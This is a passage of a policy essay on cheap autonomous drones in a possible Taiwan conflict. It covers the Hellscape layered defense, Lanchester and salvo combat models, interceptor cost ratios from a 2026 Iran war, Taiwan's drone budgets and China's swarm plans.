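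Drones have since become more capable and far more common. Ukrainian companies now sell simple "pixel lock" software, which keeps a drone flying at the target its pilot selected even if jamming cuts the radio link. Interceptor drones costing about $15,000 have shot down thousands of Russia's long-range attack drones. At the end of 2024, Ukraine said one of its drone boats had destroyed a helicopter for the first time. Pettyjohn and Campbell now call cheap drones "the ultimate asymmetric capability", a more favorable judgment than the one in 2024.

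Recent evidence from Ukraine mostly supports using drones for defense. Drones have inflicted heavy losses on forces attacking across open ground, and an invading fleet would be just as exposed. But the war in Ukraine is mainly a land war, and Ukraine's successes against the Russian navy came from using drone boats together with anti-ship missiles.

### A Taiwanese Hellscape

Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that Hellscape should be a Taiwanese plan because of the problem of distance. They made the same argument in a March 2026 War on the Rocks article, "Hellscape Taiwan: A Porcupine Defense in the Drone Age". A Taiwanese plan would also work if the United States stayed out of the war, which they consider a real possibility under President Trump.

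Taiwan's forces would hide to survive China's opening bombardment, then attack once the Chinese fleet set out. They would not try to stop the bombardment, because ballistic missiles would quickly saturate Taiwan's defenses. The defense has four layers, adapted from a 2009 RAND proposal.

| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, decoys, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Damage ships and use up their interceptors |
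| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, mine-laying drones, medium-range attack drones | Slow and scatter the landing craft |
| Final run | 5 km to the beach | FPV drones, guided rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight |
| Beach | Shoreline | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles | Pin down the troops who land |

Autonomy matters most in the outer layer. Taiwan would need only a rough location for the fleet. Its drones would navigate there on their own and attack any ship their sensors found. Many would be wasted on decoys and minor vessels, but they would not depend on communications that China will probably jam. Work had wanted a network that would avoid wasting shots, whereas this plan uses large numbers of drones to compensate for the network's expected failure.

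Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate how many ships one raid might disable or sink by multiplying the number of weapons by four probabilities: that a weapon works, that it gets through and hits, that it hits a ship nothing else has hit, and that it disables or sinks that ship. For 100 one-way attack drones similar to Iran's Shahed, the result is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5 ships. For 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, it is 50 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or nearly 8. The whole raid would disable or sink about 10 ships, from a navy with more than 140 major surface warships.

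On these numbers, a drone achieves about a sixth as much as a Harpoon, which costs around $1.4 million, so drones are better value at any price below roughly $220,000. But the result depends heavily on the assumed hit rate. If one drone in ten got through and hit, instead of one in two, 100 drones would disable half a ship on average. The calculation also leaves out the main reason to fire drones and missiles together, which is that drones can exhaust a ship's defenses before the missiles arrive. Regardless of price, Taiwan may run out of missiles before it runs out of drones. In 2020 the United States approved the sale of 400 ground-launched Harpoons to Taiwan, enough for eight such raids if every missile survived until launch, though Taiwan also builds its own anti-ship missiles.

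The study calls for tens of thousands of drones but gives no breakdown by type and no total cost. It gives unit prices for some of the shorter-range weapons, such as $15,000 to $20,000 for a laser-guided rocket and $50,000 to $100,000 for an anti-ship version of the Hellfire missile. Without a total, it is hard to say what Taiwan would have to give up to pay for the plan, although Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest buying fewer fighter jets.

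A drone with a 50- to 100-kilogram warhead could wreck a ship's radar and put the ship out of action, but would be unlikely to sink it. Mines could slow a landing but not stop it unless other weapons attacked the delayed ships. Taiwan would also still need mobile air defenses to protect its drones from Chinese aircraft, which could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours in search of launchers.

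### Jamming, weather and stocks

The usual way to counter jamming is to let the drone find its own target, but this is harder at sea than in Ukraine. Most Ukrainian drones that guide themselves use cameras and recognition software, and some of that software relies on landmarks, which open water lacks. Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan's long-range drones would need small radar seekers instead. The seekers would presumably make the drones more expensive, and the plan depends on cheap drones. The problem is smaller close to shore, where operators can see the landing craft and pixel lock can guide the drone through the end of the attack.

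The study covers weather in less detail, apart from requiring that weapons in the outer layer work in rough seas. Bad weather would hinder both sides to some extent, since China also needs good weather to land troops. But winds that ground a small drone may not stop a large ship, so the defender would still need weapons for days when drones can't fly.

Supplies are a more serious worry. Ukraine's allies can send drones overland throughout the war, but ships and aircraft would have to cross a war zone to reach Taiwan. Most of what Taiwan needed in the first weeks would have to be on the island already and survive Chinese missile strikes. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose that Taiwan build its own drones and scatter small launchers among cities and forests, where pickup trucks carrying rockets would be hard to tell from ordinary ones.

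### China's own drones

China could use the same methods against the defenders. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) describes Chinese plans for swarms, including against ships and in a war over Taiwan. Hellscape is supposed to give American forces more time, but they could be in danger too. In CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025), Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American units that had spread out to survive, and that the United States could lose the war as a result. Work had recommended in 2015 that large units split up to protect themselves from guided missiles, but at that time cheap drones were not yet numerous enough to hunt small units one by one.

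Pettyjohn and Campbell's evidence includes attacks by Iran's allies on US forces since October 2023. The Americans shot down most of the drones, which usually came one or two at a time, but the attacks still injured troops and ran down stocks of interceptors. They expect China to send large mixed salvos of drones and missiles. In their tabletop exercise, American troops on an outlying Japanese island and in the Philippines struggled under sustained drone attack, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*. The exercise doesn't show how likely that outcome is, but the attacks in the Middle East show that US forces are short of cheap defenses.

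They recommend guns, inexpensive rockets, high-power microwaves that disable many drones at once, and more camouflage and hardening. For Taiwan, they add cheap interceptor drones and missiles that circle while waiting for aircraft. These missiles might keep Chinese aircraft at a distance without hitting many, an effect called virtual attrition.

### Taiwan's drone production

Taiwan is well placed to use cheap drones but makes very few of them. A Taiwanese research institute estimated in June 2025 that the island could build 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. The government's target is 180,000 a year by 2028. Pettyjohn and Campbell give two figures for Ukraine, 200,000 a month and about 4.5 million in 2025. The figures differ, but either rate is hundreds of times Taiwan's estimated capacity. Taiwanese drones are also expensive because their makers avoid Chinese parts.

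Imports fill only a little of the gap. FlightGlobal reported that the US had cleared the sale of 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 loitering munitions. Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwan's government planned to buy over 200,000 aerial drones and 1,000 drone boats, many of them made domestically, through a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion). At 10,000 a year, Taiwan's factories would need 20 years to build that many aerial drones.

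The opposition-controlled legislature then capped the budget at NT$780 billion, according to *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support* (Chuang, 2026). *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns* (Liao, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the legislature removed the items meant for domestic industry and left only arms purchases. Pettyjohn and Campbell had recommended nearly the opposite three months earlier.

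The cabinet responded with a separate bill worth NT$210 billion over six years for Taiwanese-made drones. On August 27 the legislature instead passed the opposition's version, which caps spending at NT$240 billion (about $7.6 billion) but lets lawmakers raise the limit, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). How the money is approved may matter more than the higher cap. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) warn that the government will have to renegotiate the funding every year, and Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that manufacturers expand their factories when they can count on steady orders.

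## Whether autonomy can substitute for numbers

The claim that autonomous weapons can offset an enemy's larger forces rests on four premises. Many weak weapons must be able to beat a few strong ones. Cheap weapons must cost the enemy more to stop than they cost to build. Autonomy must reduce the number of people needed for each machine. And the enemy must be unable to do the same on a larger scale.

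### Many weak weapons against a few strong ones

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the standard mathematics of this question during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts with R red units fighting G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so the two sides shrink at these rates:

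dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, only green can fall to zero, so red wins. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its number, which is Lanchester's square law. A side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to match its opponent.

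Suppose a warship can destroy one drone a minute, while a single drone would need 1,000 minutes to destroy the ship. Each drone is then a thousandth as effective as the ship. A hundred drones attacking together destroy the ship in a little over ten minutes and lose about ten drones. By Lanchester's square law, they are ten times as strong as the ship (100² × 1/1,000). If the same drones arrive one at a time, each lasts about a minute, and all hundred do only a tenth of the damage needed to destroy the ship. Lanchester's linear law then applies. Strength is effectiveness times number, so the drones are a tenth as strong as the ship (100 × 1/1,000).

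The square law applies when units can aim at their targets and all of them can fight at once. The linear law applies to one-on-one fights, and also to artillery fired blindly into an area, where a larger force presents more targets. MacKay describes another case, much like a drone attack on a fleet, in which a few strong units are surrounded by weak ones. The strong units find targets everywhere, while the weak ones can't use their full numbers. The strong units may then win at least the early stages of a battle they would lose under the square law.

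Splitting up the larger force also helps the smaller one. In MacKay's example, a side with half as many units, each three times as effective, loses a general melee but wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left if it can fight the two halves of the enemy force one after the other. Drones launched from scattered sites therefore have to arrive together, which is a good reason to want a coordinated swarm rather than just a lot of drones.

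These laws fit real battles poorly. Analysts who applied them to the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes got widely varying results, and MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting any particular battle. The laws also assume continuous fire, whereas a one-way attack drone strikes only once. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that drones behave more like salvos of missiles, for which the naval researcher Wayne Hughes devised separate equations. In Hughes's equations, a defender can stop up to a certain number of weapons per salvo, and only the rest do damage. If a ship can stop 20, a salvo of 20 does no damage, but a salvo of 30 gets ten weapons through.

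Hughes found that a weaker but dispersed force could destroy a stronger one if it struck first, although he had set out to show that navies should concentrate on fewer, more capable ships. Davis concludes that troops now have to stay spread out wherever enemy drones can reach them and gather only briefly to take an objective. This probably hurts an invader more than a defender, since landing ships have to gather off a beach.

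Simulations suggest that numbers matter a great deal in fights between drone swarms but can't make up for every weakness. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated one swarm attacking a valuable target while another defended it. The number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only with about the 0.6 power of the attackers' advantage in rate of fire. The square law would make that exponent 0.5, and the linear law would make it 1. A side outnumbered three to one would therefore need about six times the enemy's rate of fire, rather than the nine times implied by the square law. But when the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger.

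*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) also found that small differences in range mattered. Against 50 attackers with a 10 percent advantage in weapon range, the defenders needed 52 to 65 drones. When the defenders had the advantage, they needed only 30 to 37. A cruder model, in which destroyed drones continued to influence the enemy's movements, gave 21 in both cases, so these figures depend heavily on how the modelers treat losses. Greater numbers can make up for a good deal of lost quality, but not if the drones can't reach the fight, and CNAS found that many American drones would be unable to do so in the Pacific.

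### What it costs to stop a drone

Tugendhat, in *The Economics of Victory in Ukraine and Defeat in Iran*, puts the price of a Patriot interceptor at $4 million and the price of the Iranian drones it shoots down at $20,000 to $50,000. If Iran launches 100 drones that cost $35,000 each and the defender fires one Patriot at each drone, Iran spends $3.5 million and the defender spends $400 million, about 114 times as much, even if every interceptor hits.

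The drone's price is uncertain. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS gives the same range in The News International's *Iran's drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down*, but Phenomenal World (2026) notes that analysts use rough methods to reach such figures, and that one estimate for Russia's version was close to $80,000. Even at that price, the ratio would be 50 to 1.

The interceptor's price matters more. Stephen's *Iran war's new defence lesson* describes a race in the United States, India and elsewhere to build interceptors for about $5,000. At that price, stopping the same 100 drones would cost $500,000, a seventh of what Iran spent on them. TRT World reports that thousands of cheaper interceptor drones went to the Middle East, though it was unclear whether troops were using them. The huge cost ratios of 2026 are partly an accident of timing. Most American air defenses were developed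 before cheap precision weapons existed, according to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, in Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*, whereas China has had years of warning about them.

The 2026 war with Iran shows that a weaker side can run down a richer side's interceptor stocks even when most of its weapons are shot down. According to Fox News, a report by JINSA, a Washington think tank, found that defenders intercepted more than 90 percent of Iran's projectiles. But Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent of theirs. Israel let some cluster munitions through to save its advanced interceptors. Iran fired ballistic missiles as well as drones, so drones account for only part of the depletion.

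Replacing such weapons can take much longer than paying for them. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* notes that the United States had received no new interceptors for THAAD, another of its missile-defense systems, since August 2023 and expected deliveries to resume only by April 2027. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that the war cost the United States around $40 billion, but this total is less useful as evidence because it includes fuel, base damage and the cost of moving forces as well as munitions.

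Comparing the price of a drone with the price of an interceptor also leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a warship. JINSA's *Burn Rate*, a study of the shorter war of June 2025, estimated that missile strikes cost Iran $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion, while American and Israeli interceptors cost about $1.5 billion and saved many lives. JINSA thought the war probably cost Iran more, especially relative to its income per person.

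The war offers less evidence about American use of cheap weapons. Boot reports in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and recommends buying fewer expensive crewed platforms and far more low-cost drones. US forces did use LUCAS, their copy of Iran's Shahed drone. Horowitz (2026) reports in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* that the American commander in the region called it indispensable. But CSIS noted that few were available, and the commander's praise doesn't show how much it cost Iran to stop them.

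### Virtual attrition and precise mass

In *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker argue that judging weapons by "cost per shot" ignores virtual attrition, the combat power an enemy loses by changing its behavior to avoid attack. Counting destroyed launchers would have missed this effect in two wars. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunting for Scud missiles forced Iraqi launch crews to stay hidden, and launches fell by half. In 1999 NATO failed to destroy many of Serbia's mobile air-defense launchers, but the Serbs kept them hidden and their radars off, so NATO lost very few aircraft.

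They accept that cheap weapons can cause virtual attrition but give three reasons costly ones cause more of it. First, cheap weapons lack the power, speed, range and stealth that make an enemy feel constantly vulnerable, and defenders can see a drone swarm coming, as Israel did when Iran attacked in April 2024. Second, Ukraine is a poor guide to the Pacific, where the geography is different and swarms would depend on autonomy that might not be ready, or might cost too much to buy in bulk. Third, much of the notable virtual attrition in Ukraine came from expensive missiles. Russia moved part of its Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea after Ukraine used small numbers of Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, and longer-range American missiles disrupted its airfields.

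The argument about the Pacific is the strongest and agrees with CNAS's findings about distance. The argument about vulnerability is weaker than it looked in 2024, because an enemy that shoots down every drone may still have to ration its interceptors, as Israel did in 2026. The evidence from the Black Sea is mixed, since Ukraine used drone boats there as well as missiles.

Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) made the case for cheap weapons in *Stealth and Scale*, published in the same outlet six months later. Horowitz calls these weapons "precise mass", meaning they are accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. Their example of the Houthis in Yemen addresses part of the objection. The Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea with Iranian drones and other cheap weapons, which cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. Some of those costs presumably came from ships avoiding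 the area, an effect much like virtual attrition.

Horowitz and Schwartz hold that precise mass, the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, will complement expensive weapons rather than fully replace them. Submarines and stealth aircraft can survive by avoiding detection, and cheap drones can overwhelm a defense so that a better weapon can destroy the main target. They also reject the idea that cheap weapons are a stopgap until American factories can build enough expensive ones, because even the United States can afford only so many air-launched missiles at up to $2 million each.

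Horowitz and Schwartz call Replicator "an excellent start", but Horowitz is not a detached judge. He was a deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, when the Pentagon launched the program. Montgomery and colleagues would also use cheap weapons, at short range, to disrupt the front of an invasion, but they doubt that drones could destroy much of it. The two sides differ over how much of the budget to shift to such weapons, and neither article gives a figure.

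### How many people each machine needs

Autonomy could let one person supervise many drones instead of flying one, but other people would still have to transport, launch and repair them. In a hypothetical force with 1,000 drones in the air at once, flying them individually takes 1,000 pilots, while supervising them takes only 20 people if each can handle 50. If transport, launch and repair take one person for every five drones, autonomy reduces the total from 1,200 people to 220. That is about a fivefold reduction in total staff, compared with a fiftyfold reduction in operators.

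Human approval of strikes adds another limit. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve each attack and 100 drones reach their targets within five minutes, ten people must be available to approve the attacks.

Ukraine has more experience than anyone with using drones against a larger force. Its defense ministry says it has drones that can complete missions without a link to the operator, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). But its stated policy keeps people in charge of final decisions, and as of late 2025 no weapon had emerged that could find, choose among and chase different kinds of targets without human involvement. A drone that can finish its mission alone is harder to jam, but this doesn't mean that one person can direct 50 of them. Ukraine's millions of drones show that a country can field large numbers of them without much autonomy if it has enough pilots close to the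 front, but American forces arriving from across an ocean would have fewer pilots there.

Bryan Clark (2023), an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress that calling uncrewed systems "autonomous" is an overstatement because they depend on other forces for everything from navigation to logistics. He said that the more complicated a task is, the less time a machine can do it alone. A land mine can wait for 50 years because it responds only to contact, while a torpedo can do a much harder task, but only briefly. Some of the Pentagon's most prominent programs needed machines that could do complicated tasks for a long time, which required years of research.

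His advice was to organize the work around what machines can already do. In a warehouse, for example, simple carts can bring shelves to a worker, who then handles more orders, so robots don't need to walk to the shelves and pick out items as a person would. Similarly, drones accompanying fighters could jam enemy radar instead of carrying out attacks alone in heavily defended airspace. This would replace fewer people than a fully independent swarm, but it would depend less on unproven software. Autonomy has improved since 2023, but Replicator's trouble finding software to command many kinds of drones suggests that this part of his warning was sound.

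Coordination can also reduce the number of machines a force needs. In another simulation, Clark and colleagues had underwater drones divide up and search an area while some were lost at random. In one example with three drones, losing one cut coverage to 66 percent when the drones didn't communicate, but when they shared information, the survivors took over the missing drone's share. The simulation assumed that messages arrived instantly, which is optimistic for small underwater vehicles.

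The clearest saving so far is in shipbuilding. Horowitz reports that the first of the Navy's large uncrewed ships was going to cost $500 million, largely because the Navy wanted the option of putting a crew aboard, which requires beds, kitchens, heating and cooling. The *Defiant*, a test ship built never to carry a crew, cost about $25 million. Removing the crew explains only part of the difference, because the *Defiant* is also much smaller, at 240 tons compared with a planned 1,000 to 2,000 for the Navy's large ship, and the $25 million excludes weapons and mission equipment. Horowitz acknowledges that the Navy still has to show such ships can work reliably under jamming and cyberattack.

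New equipment also needs people who know how to use it. *The Limits of Naval Technology Alone* (Severini and Biddle, 2026) compares two Second World War battles. At Savo Island in 1942, eight Japanese ships without radar faced 17 Allied warships, 15 of which had it. The Allies lost four cruisers and the Japanese lost no ships, because tired Allied crews did not trust or understand their radar and the chain of command had broken down. Fifteen months later, at Cape St. George, five American ships with the same radar technology sank three of five Japanese ships and lost none. By then the Navy had created a room on each ship to combine radar, radio and sonar reports, and the captains had rehearsed their plan. The Navy's autonomous aircraft have never been in combat, and Severini and Biddle ask which of the two battles their first fight will resemble.

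### Whether China can match it

Cheap weapons favor the side that can build the most of them, which is probably China. Ditter cites an industry association's estimate that Chinese companies control 90 percent of the international consumer drone market. That figure covers civilian sales, but many of the factories and parts in the supply chain that China dominates can also be used to make weapons.

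China is also working on swarms. Chinese writers say their country started late but is catching up with the United States or even passing it. In 2020, a state-owned company tested a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and in 2021 it tested a launcher for up to 200. These tests show that China can launch many drones quickly, which is easier than getting them to fight together under jamming.

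Some Chinese officers now make the same argument as the Americans, though China has more factories. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarizes an article published on March 17, 2026, in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article cites Lanchester's square law to argue that large, networked swarms of cheap drones could win through quantity and partly replace the pursuit of better, more expensive weapons. This would depend on low costs, mass production and a steady supply of drones to the troops. The article also notes that drones don't get tired or frightened, but it leaves planning and the response to surprises to people. McCauley thinks such ideas could change what the PLA buys, though the article is the work of theorists and is not yet policy.

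The square law makes this a serious problem for the American plan. If China had three times as many equally good drones, it would have nine times the strength in a fight between the two drone forces. Bryan Clark warned in 2023 that China could field targets more cheaply and in larger numbers than the United States could produce successful shots at them. Instead of competing on numbers, he advised combining uncrewed systems in ways China had not prepared for, to make American forces less predictable.

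The usual reply, that a defender only has to stop an invasion and doesn't have to win a drone war, assumes that China invades. In an invasion, Taiwan would aim its drones at landing ships, which China needs to land an army and which are much harder to replace than drones. Ditter found Chinese writers studying ways to detect, jam, destroy and hide from swarms that threaten their navy, a threat he thinks would be especially acute during an invasion of Taiwan. But the PLA is also studying how to use swarms in a blockade, which would give it more time to wear down Taiwan's stocks. Even in an invasion, Chinese drones could hunt for Taiwan's launchers, so having more drones would still help China.

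Horowitz makes a different case for the US Navy, which can grow only slowly by other means. It had 291 ships in May 2026, against a goal of 355 set by law, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have 283 in 2027. American shipyards were building 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year when the Navy needed two. The United States has dozens of yacht yards and other small shipyards that could build autonomous warships under 200 feet long. A ship the size of the *Defiant* could carry eight missiles, and a larger version could carry 16. Congress has provided $2.1 billion for such ships, enough to buy 84 at the *Defiant*'s price, not counting weapons or sensors.

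He also wants small attack boats for Hellscape and cheaper missiles to arm the fleet. The Navy plans to spend $1.6 billion on about 4,500 low-cost missiles by 2031, or roughly $356,000 each. Its 2027 request works out to about $442,000 each, so the price still has to fall to meet that average.

This is a good argument that autonomous ships would enlarge the fleet sooner than waiting for more destroyers and submarines, but it doesn't establish that China would fall behind. Severini and Biddle describe China's shipbuilding capacity as vastly superior and possibly decisive in a long war, and Chinese yards could build small autonomous ships too.
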